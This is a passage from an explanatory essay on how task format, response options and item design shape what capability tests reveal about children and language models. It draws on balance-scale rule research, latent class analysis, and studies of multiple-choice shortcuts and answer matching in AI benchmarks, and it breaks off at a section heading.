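# How Task Format and Response Options Change What a Capability Test Measures

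## Competence, performance and what a capability test measures

A capability test is a set of tasks from which a tester infers what someone or something can do. Psychologists give such tests to infants, schoolchildren, adults and chimpanzees, and companies and governments give them to AI systems. The tester sees only the answers, and changing the test conditions can change the score even when the test-taker stays the same. These conditions include whether the test-taker chooses from a list of answers, whether they get feedback on which answers were right, and how wide a range of problems the test covers.

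Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe an unusually clear case in *Knowing Without Naming*, which studies language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model takes in a text, called the prompt, and continues it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It has learned from an enormous body of text to predict the next token, and *Line Goes Up?* (2025) points out that the same prediction also produces a model's mathematics and computer code.

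The researchers asked the model Qwen2.5-72B for the word meaning the belief that a country should run its foreign relations on its own, without consulting others. The right answer was "unilateralism", but the model answered "isolationism" 21 times out of 21. When the researchers offered four words to choose from, it picked "unilateralism" in all four orderings they tried. When they repeated the open question and added that the word begins with u, it answered "unilateralism" 20 times out of 20. It never gave that answer in 20 fresh tries without the letter, or in tries with a wrong letter.

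A tester who used only the open question would therefore report that the model doesn't know the word, while the list alone would lead to the opposite conclusion. This pattern is common, though rarely this clear-cut. Across six models, the share of English words that a model never produced in 21 attempts ranged from 15 to 29 percent. Among those missed words that had a clear result on the four-option test, the models could pick out about 11 for every one they couldn't.

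### From linguistics to the nursery

In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, "the speaker-hearer's knowledge of his language", from performance, "the actual use of language in concrete situations". Everyday speech contains false starts, broken rules and sentences that change plan halfway through, because memory limits, distraction and error affect it as well as knowledge of the language. For Chomsky, the linguist has to infer from this speech the system of rules that the speaker has mastered. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, the psychologist Chaz Firestone (2020) contrasts a native speaker who blurts out "I swimmed yesterday" but still knows how to conjugate "swim" with an English speaker who cannot follow Mandarin because they lack the knowledge.

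Asking test-takers about their own competence doesn't solve the problem. Chomsky warned that speakers' reports about their competence may be mistaken, and Xia and colleagues found a similar problem when they let models report that a word was on the tip of the tongue. They detected no reliable difference in how often a model reported this for words it could recognise and for words it could not.

Outside linguistics, the two terms now have looser meanings. Competence is the underlying ability or knowledge that a tester wants to measure, and performance is what the test-taker does under the conditions of a particular test. Developmental psychologists found the distinction useful early on because young children are hard to test. Carlson and Dillon (1979), in *Effects of Testing Conditions on Piaget Matrices and Order of Appearance Problems*, cite a 1969 work by Flavell and Wohlwill that applied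 it to Jean Piaget's reasoning tasks. On that account, competence is a child's "true" level, which nobody can measure directly and which performance on a set of tasks can only approximate.

One of Piaget's tasks illustrates why the distinction between competence and performance matters. An adult lays out two matching rows of tokens, pushes the tokens in one row together until they touch, and asks whether one row has more or both have the same number. JoVE, a publisher of filmed experiments, describes a demonstration in which some children watched the adult move the tokens on purpose and others saw a "naughty bear" disturb them. It reports that 12 percent of answers were correct when the adult moved the tokens and 62 percent when the bear did, so more than a third were still wrong with the bear. The most likely explanation for the difference is that the children understood the question differently.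 An adult who deliberately rearranges something and then asks about it seems to be hinting that something has changed. Different children took part in each condition, so the results show that framing matters for a group but not which children would have passed one version and failed the other.

The gap can be even wider with infants. Babies drop their favourite toys, which could mean that they don't know unsupported objects fall, or only that they have poor control of their hands. Psychologists therefore built tests around where infants look, which they control much better. When infants watch a puppet show in which an object either rests on a surface or floats in the air, they look measurably longer at the floating object. Firestone concludes that infants know about gravity even at the age when they drop their toys.

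That conclusion may be a little hasty. In a related looking experiment, four-month-olds had looked longer when an object seemed to have passed through a shelf. *Predicting the Outcomes of Physical Events* (Hood, Carey and Prasada, 2000) turned that experiment into a search game for two-year-olds. Three times, a child saw a ball fall behind a screen and then saw it lying on the floor of a small stage. The experimenter then added a solid shelf, with one cup on top and another underneath, replaced the screen, dropped the ball again and asked the child to find it. Only 12 of 30 two-year-olds correctly reached for the upper cup, compared with 14 of 15 children about half a year older. The two-year-olds seem to have searched where they had earlier seen the ball land. They didn't simply favour low cups, since 25 of 30 chose the upper one in a version with no falling ball.

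To find the ball, a child must know that balls don't go through shelves, but must also plan and hold back a habit. Psychologists call these extra requirements auxiliary demands. Two-year-olds may have the knowledge but fail the search game because of these demands. Or looking longer may require less than the knowledge an adult would use to predict where the ball is. Nobody can tell from the scores alone which test comes closer to measuring an understanding of solid objects.

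Removing an auxiliary demand doesn't always reveal a hidden competence. Chimpanzees lack the vocal tract to speak English, so researchers raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, among humans and taught him American Sign Language. Nim picked up some words and short phrases but never learned the syntax. Firestone takes his failure on this fairer test to strengthen the original conclusion that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

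### Two ways to be wrong

A tester who infers competence directly from performance can make two kinds of error, which Carlson and Dillon describe in statistical terms. In a Type II error, or false negative, the child has the ability but fails, perhaps because they misunderstood the question or forgot part of it. In a Type I error, or false positive, the child lacks the ability but passes by guessing or by using some irrelevant procedure. Testers of AI systems are prone to both errors. *Representation in large language models* (2025) notes that people often take a good benchmark score as enough to establish competence, and a bad one as enough to rule it out.

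Language models have had trouble counting the letters in "strawberry", but this may be a false negative. The model receives the word as tokens, perhaps "str", "aw" and "berry", rather than as letters, so *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) compares the failure to a limit of perception. Whether the result is a false negative depends on what the test is meant to measure. The token format is an auxiliary demand if the tester wants to know whether the model can count, but it is part of the task if someone plans to rely on the model to check spelling.

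*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives another example from false-belief tests, which check whether the test-taker understands that another person can believe something untrue. A base model, which has not yet been trained to follow instructions, may be unable to reply in the form the test requires, but its competence may still show in the probabilities it assigns to the possible continuations.

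False positives are harder to notice because people rarely look for the cause of a correct answer. In February 2026 a question spread on social media about someone who wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away. Should they walk or drive? They should drive, because the car has to be there. The company Opper AI put the question to 53 models, and only five answered correctly across repeated trials. But Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Model Says Walk* that even "drive" is ambiguous evidence. A model might say it because the car must be at the car wash, or because it tends to pick the more cautious option whatever the errand. These explanations predict different answers only if the errand changes, for example to buying a gift card at the car wash, when the person should walk.

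Li and colleagues therefore wrote 100 pairs of everyday scenarios in which an edit of a few words removes the hidden requirement and reverses the right answer. Write *p*<sub>A</sub> for how often a model chooses the cautious option when the requirement applies, and *p*<sub>R</sub> for how often it still does so when the requirement is gone. An ordinary test reports only *p*<sub>A</sub>. Their measure, selectivity, is

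*S* = *p*<sub>A</sub> − *p*<sub>R</sub>

A model that always says "drive" gets full marks on the ordinary test and an *S* of zero. None of the ten models tested did this, but all of them chose the cautious option in 12 to 39 percent of trials where it was wrong, compared with about 10 percent for human raters. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best ordinary score, with a *p*<sub>A</sub> of 1.00, but its *p*<sub>R</sub> of 0.18 put it fourth under the paired measure. A tendency to favour one answer regardless of the item is a response bias. Here it is also a shortcut, because it can produce the scored answer without the ability the tester meant to measure.

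The car-wash question also shows how hard it can be to tell which error a model has made. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) tested one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on the question under six prompts, with 20 trials each. The model never answered correctly when given only the question. It answered correctly 6 times when the prompt also gave it a role and told it where the car was parked. Replacing the car's location with an instruction to write out the situation, task, action and result before concluding raised this to 17. In all 17 correct trials, the model described the task as getting the car to the car wash, while in the three failures it framed the task around the person.

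The pattern in the task statements gives some support to the reading that the bare question produced a false negative, which the better prompt corrected. But Jo used only the version in which "drive" is correct, so the experiment cannot rule out that the longer prompt pushed the model towards driving in general. Results from Li and colleagues give that worry some basis. They tried three kinds of reasoning prompt on four other models, and only one of the twelve combinations gave a reliable gain in selectivity, which was small.

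### Why every evaluation has a format

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. A capability evaluation is an attempt to measure what a system can do in some area, often with one or more benchmarks. Definitions of "evaluation" vary. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) defines it as a set of tasks presented to a model, while noting that others reserve the word for the testing activity as a whole. The network, made up of nine countries and the European Union, wrote the document as guidance for outside evaluators.

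No capability test measures a competence directly. Somebody has to decide which items to include, how to word the prompt, what form the answer may take and how to score it. Giving every model the same prompt makes the scores comparable, but if the prompt suits a particular model badly, that model's score reveals little about what it could have done. Agreement on how to make these decisions is recent and partial. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 request for comments from the US standards agency NIST, described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

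Four of the choices arise for children, adults and machines alike:

- Response options are the answers that the test allows and can record, such as an open question or a list of four words.
- Feedback is whatever the test-taker learns during the test about how well it is doing.
- Item range is the variety and spread of the problems. It matters especially when a tester wants to know which rule a child is using, as in the balance-scale task, where children predict which side of a scale will go down. Two different rules can give identical answers on a narrow set of items.
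- Trial balance is the proportion in which item types and correct answers occur. If "drive" is right every time, a fondness for driving looks like reasoning.

Testing an AI system involves choices that have no close human counterpart. An evaluator can set a model's reasoning effort (roughly how much working it does before it answers), switch its safeguards on or off, and add a scaffold, which is software that supplies tools, memory or a procedure for working in steps. The evaluator also decides how many attempts to allow. A person who fails to name a word remembers having failed, but a model can start afresh each time, so whether it is judged unable to do something depends on how many attempts it gets. Xia and colleagues calculate that a word a model would produce on one try in ten has a 12 percent chance of never appearing in 20 tries (0.9 to the power 20). Another 20 tries recovered about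 11 percent of the English words they had classed as failures. All such efforts to draw out an ability, from changes in wording to extra training, are called elicitation.

One way to handle so many settings is to report a profile of results instead of a single score. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the logical form of a problem fixed, varies how the problem looks, and reports where a model succeeds and where it fails. Such a profile does not by itself identify the cause of a failure.

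For any condition of a test, we can ask whether it changes the result and what the change shows about the test-taker. An experiment can settle the first question if the tester alters only that condition. Interpreting the change takes more argument, and Firestone's guidelines for fair comparison between humans and machines are one attempt to make that interpretation more rigorous. A better score may mean that the tester has removed an obstacle, given away part of the answer or made a shortcut available. In the case of "unilateralism", the letter u changed the result from 0 in 20 to 20 in 20. It may have helped the model retrieve a word it had stored, or it may have narrowed a search through all the words that roughly fit the definition. Xia and colleagues' controls could not distinguish between these explanations.

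## How a rule is inferred from a pattern of answers

Two test-takers may reach the same score by different methods, and their mistakes can help a tester tell which method each one used. Psychologists have explored this idea most thoroughly with the balance-scale task, which Bärbel Inhelder and Jean Piaget described in 1958. A child sees a beam resting on a central support, the fulcrum, with evenly spaced pegs along both arms. The experimenter puts equally heavy weights on one peg on each side while a pin holds the beam still. The child then predicts whether the beam will tip left, tip right, or balance.

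To get the right answer every time, the child has to multiply the number of weights on each side by their distance from the fulcrum, which gives the torque. The side with the larger torque goes down. Four weights at distance 2, written 4@2, have a torque of 8, so they go down against 2@3, which has a torque of 6.

### Siegler's rules

In 1976 the psychologist Robert Siegler proposed that children solve balance scale problems with one of four rules. *Rule transition on the balance scale task* (Jansen, Raijmakers and Visser, 2007) explains that Siegler identified the rules after interviewing children, then designed problems that would reveal a child's rule without the child having to explain it.

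- Rule I: compare only the number of weights. If the numbers are equal, the beam balances.
- Rule II: compare the number of weights first, and look at distance only if the numbers are equal.
- Rule III: look at both weight and distance, and guess if they favour different sides.
- Rule IV: compare the torques.

Siegler sorted the problems into six types. On balance items the two sides are identical, on weight items only the number of weights differs, and on distance items only their distance from the fulcrum differs. The other three types are conflict items, in which one side has more weights and the other has its weights further out. The side with more weights goes down on conflict-weight items, the side with weights further out goes down on conflict-distance items, and the beam stays level on conflict-balance items.

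Other researchers later added a fifth rule, the addition rule. A child using it adds the number of weights to the distance on each side and picks the side with the larger sum. This gives the right answer on some conflict items but not others, so *The Balance-Scale Task Revisited* (Hofman, Visser and colleagues, 2015) splits each conflict type in two and lists the percentage of correct answers that each rule predicts. The table gives these percentages, with an example of each type.

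| Item type | Example (left, right) | Rule I | Rule II | Rule III | Addition | Rule IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance | 3@2, 3@2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Weight | 4@2, 2@2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Distance | 3@1, 3@4 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Conflict-weight, adding works | 4@2, 2@3 | 100 | 100 | 33 | 100 | 100 |
| Conflict-weight, adding fails | 3@2, 1@5 | 100 | 100 | 33 | 0 | 100 |
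| Conflict-distance, adding works | 3@1, 1@4 | 0 | 0 | 33 | 100 | 100 |
| Conflict-distance, adding fails | 5@1, 2@3 | 0 | 0 | 33 | 0 | 100 |
| Conflict-balance, adding works | 3@2, 2@3 | 0 | 0 | 33 | 100 | 100 |
| Conflict-balance, adding fails | 4@1, 2@2 | 0 | 0 | 33 | 0 | 100 |

*Nature, Nurture, and Connections* (McClelland and Jenkins, 1991) describes how Siegler used such predictions in a 1981 study. Each child judged 24 problems, four of each of the six types, without feedback. Siegler compared the child's answers with those each rule predicted, and scored the child as using a rule if there were fewer than four mismatches. About 90 percent of the children fitted one of the four rules. Children up to about six or seven typically ignored distance, while college students mostly fitted Rule III or Rule IV.

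Much of this would not have been visible in the total score. On such a test, a child who follows Rule II perfectly gets the 12 items without a conflict and the four conflict-weight items right, for a total of 16. A child who follows Rule III also averages 16, from the same 12 items plus a third of the 12 conflict items. According to the table, children should get worse at conflict-weight items as they advance from Rule II to Rule III, because they stop trusting weight alone before they know how to combine it with distance.

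Guessing is very unlikely to produce the pattern of a rule with definite answers. Someone who guessed among the three options on every problem would have less than a one in ten million chance of departing from Rule I on fewer than four problems. However, the method cannot rule out a different procedure that gives the same answers.

### When adding looks like multiplying

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a child adds or multiplies. On 4@2 against 2@3, adding gives 6 against 5 and multiplying gives 8 against 6, so both rules predict that the left side goes down. On 3@1 against 1@4, adding gives 4 against 5 and multiplying gives 3 against 4, so both predict that the right side does. More problems like these would not show which rule the child uses. But on 3@2 against 1@5, adding gives 5 against 6 and multiplying gives 6 against 5, so a child who adds will choose the right side and a child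 who multiplies will choose the left.

Problems that require multiplication are rare. Dandurand and Shultz (2009), in *Modeling Acquisition of a Torque Rule on the Balance-scale Task*, counted them for a scale with five pegs on each side and up to five weights on a peg. Of the 625 possible problems, 200 are conflict items, and adding solves all but 52 of those. Someone who always adds would get 573 of the 625 right, or 92 percent, without understanding torque. Dandurand and Shultz note that many older experiments ignored the addition rule, as did most computer models of the task until shortly before 2009.

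One weakness of Siegler's method is that it can only find rules the tester has listed in advance. *The Balance-Scale Dilemma* (Normandeau, Larivée and colleagues, 1989) examined this criticism. If the list omits the addition rule and adding fails on three or fewer of the 24 problems, someone who always adds has at most three mismatches with Rule IV and is classified as a multiplier. If adding fails on more problems, the same person gets some conflict items right and others wrong, which can look like the guessing of Rule III.

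Better items can separate adders from multipliers, but some pairs of procedures give the same answers to every possible item. Jansen and colleagues describe a "buggy rule" in which the child imagines moving the larger pile outwards one peg at a time, removing one weight at each step, until the two sides match in either weight or distance. On 3@2 against 1@5, the left pile becomes 2@3 and then 1@4. The weights are now equal and the right pile is further out, so the child picks the right side, as an adder would. The two rules always give the same answer because each step takes one from the weight and adds one to the distance, leaving their sum unchanged.

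Answers alone can't distinguish these two procedures. Van der Maas and Jansen measured response times in 191 people aged 6 to 22 for *What response times tell of children's behavior on the balance scale task* (2003), and the times favoured the buggy rule over the addition rule. Children whose answers fitted Rule II took unexpectedly long over conflict items, although a child following that rule would stop after finding that the weights were unequal. The researchers concluded that these children do consider distance but don't always apply it correctly.

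A test-taker's answers alone reveal only an apparent rule, the one that best reproduces those answers on a given set of items, whether or not the test-taker is using it.

### Finding groups with latent class analysis

Siegler's method also needs a limit on how many mismatches to allow, which the theory does not specify. Siegler allowed up to three in 24. Dandurand and Shultz diagnosed the final stage from 20 correct answers in 24, which allows four, so someone with exactly four errors would have mastered the task only by their standard. Their criteria also overlap. A child who follows Rule II perfectly also meets the criteria for Rule III, because the child gets all the easy items right and fewer than ten of the 12 conflict items. Dandurand and Shultz therefore gave Rule II priority.

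Latent class analysis is a statistical method that avoids choosing a cut-off by hand. It assumes that the test-takers belong to a number of hidden groups, or classes, and that members of a class share the same probabilities of giving each answer to each item. The probability of a whole set of answers **r** is then

*P*(**r**) = Σ<sub>*c*</sub> *P*(*c*) × Π<sub>*i*</sub> *P*(*r*<sub>*i*</sub> | *c*)

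Here *P*(*c*) is the share of test-takers in class *c*, and *P*(*r*<sub>*i*</sub> | *c*) is the probability that a member of that class gives answer *r*<sub>*i*</sub> to item *i*. The product multiplies these probabilities across the items, which assumes that answers are independent once the class is known. The sum adds the results across the classes. The researcher fits the model with one class, two classes and so on, and keeps the version that best balances fit and simplicity. The researcher then compares each class with the known rules and names it. The model allows for occasional slips, because members of a class can give the expected answer, for example, 90 percent of the time instead of always.

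Once the model has been fitted, the researcher can work out how likely it is that a particular child belongs to each class:

*P*(*c* | **r**) = *P*(*c*) × Π<sub>*i*</sub> *P*(*r*<sub>*i*</sub> | *c*) / *P*(**r**)

A model might contain two equally large classes, adders and multipliers, whose members give their own rule's answer with probability 0.9 and each of the other two answers with probability 0.05. A child who chooses the left side on 4@2 against 2@3 still has a 50 percent chance of being a multiplier, because both classes choose left equally often. If the child then chooses left on 3@2 against 1@5, the probability rises to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.05), or about 95 percent. So a class membership probability measures how well the model can place a child among the classes it contains, not how likely the child is to have the corresponding rule in mind.

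Jansen and van der Maas (1997), in *Statistical Test of the Rule Assessment Methodology by Latent Class Analysis*, applied the method to 484 pupils in grades 7 and 8. They found rules, but some differed from Siegler's, and no latent class matched the correct rule.

Hofman and colleagues later reanalysed a larger set of paper tests, taken by 779 children, and found nine classes. Six resembled recognisable rules: Rule I, Rule II, Rule IV, the addition rule, a rule that gives priority to distance, and an implausible rule in which the side with the nearer weights goes down. The model assigned children to the Rule I class with confidence, at an average membership probability of 0.95. The average was 0.75 for the Rule IV class and 0.65 for the Rule II and addition classes. It was between 0.56 and 0.63 for the three classes not listed above, which Hofman and colleagues did not interpret as distinct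 rules.

Researchers disagree about small classes. *Rule following and rule use in the balance-scale task* (Shultz and Takane, 2007) argued that latent class analysis tends to produce small, unreliable classes that are hard to interpret, and that researchers should discount them. A reply, *Towards better computational models of the balance scale task* (van der Maas, Quinlan and Jansen, 2007), reported new simulations in which the method detected small classes reliably. It also pointed out that Siegler's method is similar to a very restricted latent class analysis, so going back to it would not remove the problem. Hofman and colleagues take a middle position, citing a simulation in which the method recovered the right number of classes but estimated the answer probabilities of a class of 20 people very imprecisely. That seems a good reason to accept that a small class exists but be careful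 about what to call it.

The inferred rule also depends on the researcher's choices. In an earlier study, Jansen and van der Maas tested 314 children twice in one session. Their latent class analysis assigned 39 percent of the children to Rule II on the first test and 32 percent on the second, even though scores had improved. In the thesis version of *A Connectionist Model of a Continuous Developmental Transition*, Schapiro (2009) traced this drop to the analysis having defined the classes separately for each test, with three classes in the first and four in the second. When she reanalyzed the same answers using the first test's classes for both tests, Rule II rose from 39 to 50 percent.

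### Distinct rules or degrees of weight

All of this assumes that children use something like a rule. On a rival account, a child weighs both cues at once but gives more importance to one of them. Children would then differ by degree, and as they develop they would gradually change how much weight they give each cue.

Hofman and colleagues turned the account into a statistical model, the weighted-sum model. Let Δ*w* be the number of weights on the right minus the number on the left, and Δ*d* the distance on the right minus the distance on the left. The child combines them as

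θ = αΔ*w* + (1 − α)Δ*d*

The weight parameter α, between 0 and 1, describes how much the child relies on the number of weights rather than distance. The threshold *C* describes how large the combined difference θ must be before the child expects the beam to tip. The child answers "right" if θ is above *C*, "left" if it is below −*C*, and "balance" otherwise.

When *C* is zero, an α of 1 gives the answers of Rule I, and an α of 0.5 gives those of the addition rule. An α of 0.9 gives exactly the answers of Rule II on a five-peg scale. One extra weight then counts for 0.9, while the largest possible difference in distance, four pegs, counts for only 0.4, so distance decides the answer only when the weights are equal. If *C* rises to 0.4 while α stays at 0.9, distance never decides the answer, and the answers become those of Rule I. A child could therefore appear to move from Rule I to Rule II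 because the threshold *C* had gradually fallen.

The weighted sum cannot reproduce every pattern of answers, however. The items 3@1 against 1@4 and 3@2 against 1@5 have the same differences in weight and distance, so the weighted sum must give the same answer to both, whatever the values of α and *C*. Someone who multiplies weight by distance chooses the right side on the first and the left side on the second.

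The two accounts make different predictions. If children follow distinct rules, they should fall into separate groups, and a child should find all items of one type equally hard. If they weigh the cues by degrees, they should spread out more smoothly and do better when the torques differ more. On the paper test, the estimates of α did form separate clusters. The best estimate was 1 for 277 of the 779 children (36 percent), 0 for 19, and around 0.5 for most of the others. That favours distinct groups, although Hofman and colleagues judged the shape of the distribution by eye and call for a formal test. An estimate of 1 also does not necessarily mean that a child ignores distance. Hofman and colleagues estimated α from conflict items only, and on a five-peg scale with *C* at zero, every α above 0.8 gives the same answers to those items. The cluster at 1 includes Rule II children, who use distance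 when the weights are equal.

The evidence on torque differences leans towards a graded effect. In *A connectionist model of a continuous developmental transition* (2009), Schapiro and McClelland found that accuracy rose across the whole range of differences, using the same data from which supporters of rules had argued that only extreme differences matter. Hofman and colleagues also found an effect at fairly small differences, but it was much weaker in the paper tests than in an online game with feedback. When they analysed each item type of the paper test separately, the assumption that all items of a type are equally hard fitted best in eight of 13 classes.

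Schapiro and McClelland presented a small artificial neural network that learns from examples and contains no stated rules, but still went through periods of answering like a Rule I child and then like a Rule II child. They compared it with the 314 children from the study by Jansen and van der Maas, who had seen a series of items with equal weights in which the difference in distance first grew and then shrank. A child who suddenly discovers that distance matters should start answering correctly partway through and continue to do so. Twenty-six children did this. Another 11 started answering correctly but switched back when the difference shrank to the size at which they had started, as they would if they only noticed distance when the difference was large enough. Both numbers are small, and nine children also showed a "sudden" change in a control series in which the distance stayed the same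 and only the shade of the weights varied.

Changes between the first and second test give a better idea of how often children jump from Rule I to Rule II. Of the five items the researchers analysed, a Rule I child should get one right and a Rule II child should get four. Schapiro found that among children who began with one right and improved, 57 percent scored between one and four on the second test. Many of the changes were therefore partial, but a substantial minority of children went straight to the higher level, and the network did this less often than the children.

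Neither side now defends a pure version of its account. Jansen and colleagues, who favour rules, checked Siegler's four rules against a list of criteria, including whether a child's answers are consistent throughout a test and whether the change from one rule to the next is abrupt. Rule I met them all, Rule II met most, and they doubted that Rule III is a proper rule. Schapiro and McClelland accept that some children may use explicit rules, especially when they multiply. The most plausible reading is that children use real rules at the two ends of development and something more graded in between.

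A tester should be careful with the labels even when a child's answers fit a rule perfectly. In the weighted-sum model, a child with an α of 0.9 and a *C* of 0.25 notices a distance difference of three or four pegs when the weights are equal, but answers "balance" when the difference is one or two. This child's answers will all fit Rule I if the distance items on a test all have small differences, and Rule II if they all have large ones. The apparent rule therefore depends on both the child and the set of items.

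## Choosing from a list of permitted answers

The rule a test-taker seems to follow depends on which answers the test can record as well as on its items. On the balance scale, a child who expects something other than left, right or balance still has to pick one of the three, and the tester never finds out what the child expected. A closed list also gives away information, because test-takers can usually assume that one of the answers is right, and it lets someone with no idea score points by guessing.

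### Mistakes that the list leaves out

Filion and Sirois (2021), in *Children's (Mis)understanding of the Balance Beam (Online Edition)*, asked 40 children about each arm of a balance scale separately to see what they would say without the usual list of answers. Half were four or five years old and half were nine or ten. On a video call, each child watched an experimenter tip a wooden scale and chose three arrangements of weights to try out. The child then looked at 16 pictures of the scale and said what the blue arm and the red arm would each do.

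The beam was a single piece of wood, so one arm could only go down if the other went up. Nine of the 20 younger children gave a total of 41 answers that broke this rule, usually by predicting that both arms would go down. The older children gave none. The usual three options don't include these answers. A child who expects both arms to go down when the two sides are identical would probably choose "balance" and be marked correct. Filion and Sirois therefore suspect that decades of research may have overestimated what young children understand about the scale.

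Asking about the arms one at a time may have caused some of the errors, though, by suggesting that they move independently. The scale's bell may also have contributed. It hung above the scale for some children and below it for others, and impossible predictions of downward movement were more common when it was below. Asking about each arm may therefore exaggerate a real misunderstanding that the usual test can hide.

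The list seems to do less harm with older test-takers. Normandeau and colleagues tested high-school students on balance-scale problems using both the rule method and a Piaget-style interview, in which the tester judges a student's explanations. The results broadly agreed about each student's level, except for students whose choices fitted Rule III.

A short list of answers can also make people's reasoning look more fixed than it is. Erb and Kloos, in *Signs of Non-Linearity in Base-Rate Neglect*, gave 24 students problems about a person picked at random from a group. In one, the group contains 5 sixteen-year-olds and 995 fifty-year-olds, and the person, Ellen, likes hip hop and has a small nose piercing. Half the students chose which age was more likely, and the other half wrote down a probability. Some students read the group sizes before the description, and others read them after.

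When the description and the group sizes pointed to different answers, the students who had two options chose the larger group only 19 percent of the time, and the order of the information made no detectable difference. Order had a large effect on the students who wrote probabilities. Those who read the group sizes first put nearly all their answers on the correct side of 50 percent, while those who read them last did so on only 31 percent of the conflicting problems.

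The written probabilities suggest that people can use group sizes under some conditions, though a psychologist who saw only the two-option results might conclude that people neglect them. But each combination of format and order had only six students. The wording also changed, from "What is most likely?" to "What is the probability that Ellen is sixteen?", so the response options may not explain the whole difference.

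### Producing an answer and picking one

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, describe the difference between the two formats formally. Let *Q* be a question and *A*<sub>Q</sub> the set of all its correct answers. In an open test, the model *F* sees only the question and produces a response

*R* = *F*(*Q*), which is correct if *R* ∈ *A*<sub>Q</sub>

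In a multiple-choice test, the tester takes one correct answer *a* and adds wrong answers *w*<sub>1</sub> to *w*<sub>*n*</sub>, known as distractors. The model then produces

*R* = *F*(*Q*, {*a*, *w*<sub>1</sub>, …, *w*<sub>*n*</sub>}), which is correct if *R* = *a*

The model now only has to separate *a* from the distractors, and it can use any feature that does so, even one unrelated to *Q*. Someone who can tell whether any proposed answer is right can always pass this test by checking each option. But someone who can pick the best of four answers relies on the guarantee that one of them is right, and may be unable to tell whether an answer shown alone is right.

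Choosing an answer can be harder than producing one. Anyone can draw two networks with different structures by giving them different numbers of links, but deciding whether two given networks have the same structure can be very difficult.

Models sometimes do worse with a list, too. *LongAudioSpan* (2026) tests five models on its benchmark of questions about long recordings, with each question in both multiple-choice and open formats. In 19 percent of cases a model succeeded only in multiple choice, and in 6 percent only in the open version. On one question, all five models gave the right answer without options, but four picked a more dramatic wrong answer when they saw the list.

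### Answering without the question

If a model can find the right option without reading the question, the test has a shortcut. Chandak and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right answer from the options alone, then tested it on options from questions not used in training. On MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam-style questions with ten options, it scored 41 percent, against 10 percent for chance. On the older MMLU, which has four options, it scored 39 percent, against 25 percent for chance. A language model wrote the extra wrong options in MMLU-Pro, and Chandak and colleagues suspect that machine-written wrong options are easier to tell apart from correct answers. On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of questions about images, their model scored 51 percent without seeing either the image or the question.

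These results show that the options contain usable clues, but a model taking the test normally may not use them, because it can see the question and may simply answer it. The clues are also harder to exploit without practice. Qwen3-4B scored 23 percent on the MMLU-Pro options before the special training.

Stronger models can do this without any special training. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) used 11,990 four-option questions from the exam for Ukrainian appeal-court judges. Claude Haiku 4.5 saw only the options, in eight random orders per item. It chose the right option all eight times on 1,419 items, where chance predicts fewer than one. Ovcharov then removed every item that the model had answered correctly at least five times. With the question still hidden, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 20 percent on the remaining 8,128 items, which is below chance, but GPT-5.6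 scored 51.5 percent.

A score above chance can also come from a tendency to pick a certain letter. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29 percent on the same items, but it answered A 92 percent of the time, and A was the right answer for 29 percent of them. Ovcharov separates the two explanations by testing the model with every right answer in the first position, then with every right answer in the second, and so on through the fourth. If a model ignores the content of the options and picks position *j* with probability *q*<sub>*j*</sub>, its accuracy will be *q*<sub>*j*</sub> when the right answers are all in position *j*. The four accuracies must then add up to 1, however strongly the model favors one letter. For GPT-5.6 they added up to 2.01, so it must have been using the content.

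Whether this counts as a shortcut depends on what the exam is meant to measure. In one item, the correct option is that children under 14 may perform "minor everyday transactions", and a distractor has "various everyday transactions". A model that recognises the first phrase from the civil code knows some law, but hasn't shown that it can apply it. Memorisation of the exam could also explain the scores, since the questions and answers have been public since 2024, but Ovcharov found no evidence that it did.

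Some kinds of options don't reveal the answer by themselves. In LEXam, another legal benchmark, the options only refer back to statements in the question, as in "i and iii", and models that saw the options alone scored at chance.

### Taking the options away

In answer matching, the model being tested sees only the question and writes a free-form answer. A second model then receives the question, that answer and a reference answer, and decides whether the two answers mean the same thing. The second model doesn't need to be able to solve the problem.

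Chandak and colleagues tried this on the hardest level of MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems. Software can check free answers to these problems by fixed rules, and the researchers used the results as ground truth. They had the model Qwen2.5-7B answer the problems, then measured how well each grading method agreed with the ground truth on individual questions. They used Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

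| Grading method | Agreement with ground truth (π) |
|---|---|
| Choosing the option with the most probable text, without showing the list | 0.07 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Having the model mark each option as true or false separately | 0.43 |
| A large judge model, DeepSeek V3, without the reference answer | 0.72 |
| Answer matching with a small model, Qwen3 1.7B | 0.97 |
| Answer matching with DeepSeek V3 | 0.98 |

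About 85 percent of the errors in ordinary multiple choice were false positives, where the model picked the right option but could not produce the answer. The true-or-false method put the model's accuracy at about 50 percent, close to the 52 percent from answer matching, but the two methods often differed on which questions the model could answer. The totals were close because the true-or-false method's errors in each direction nearly cancelled out.

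The low agreement for multiple choice means that a model's success at picking an answer poorly predicted whether it could produce one, not that anyone graded the choices wrongly.

Chandak and colleagues graded models' ordinary-language answers by hand on MMLU-Pro and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Recent models used as matchers agreed with the human graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other. The format also changed how 17 models ranked. Several small commercial chat models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, moved up when they had to write their own answers, while some open-weight models dropped considerably.

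Changing the format doesn't always change the rankings. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) compared multiple choice with free response on one day's news questions. The chatbots scored 86.9 percent in multiple choice and 70 to 71 percent in free response, but they ranked in the same order in both.

### What guessing adds

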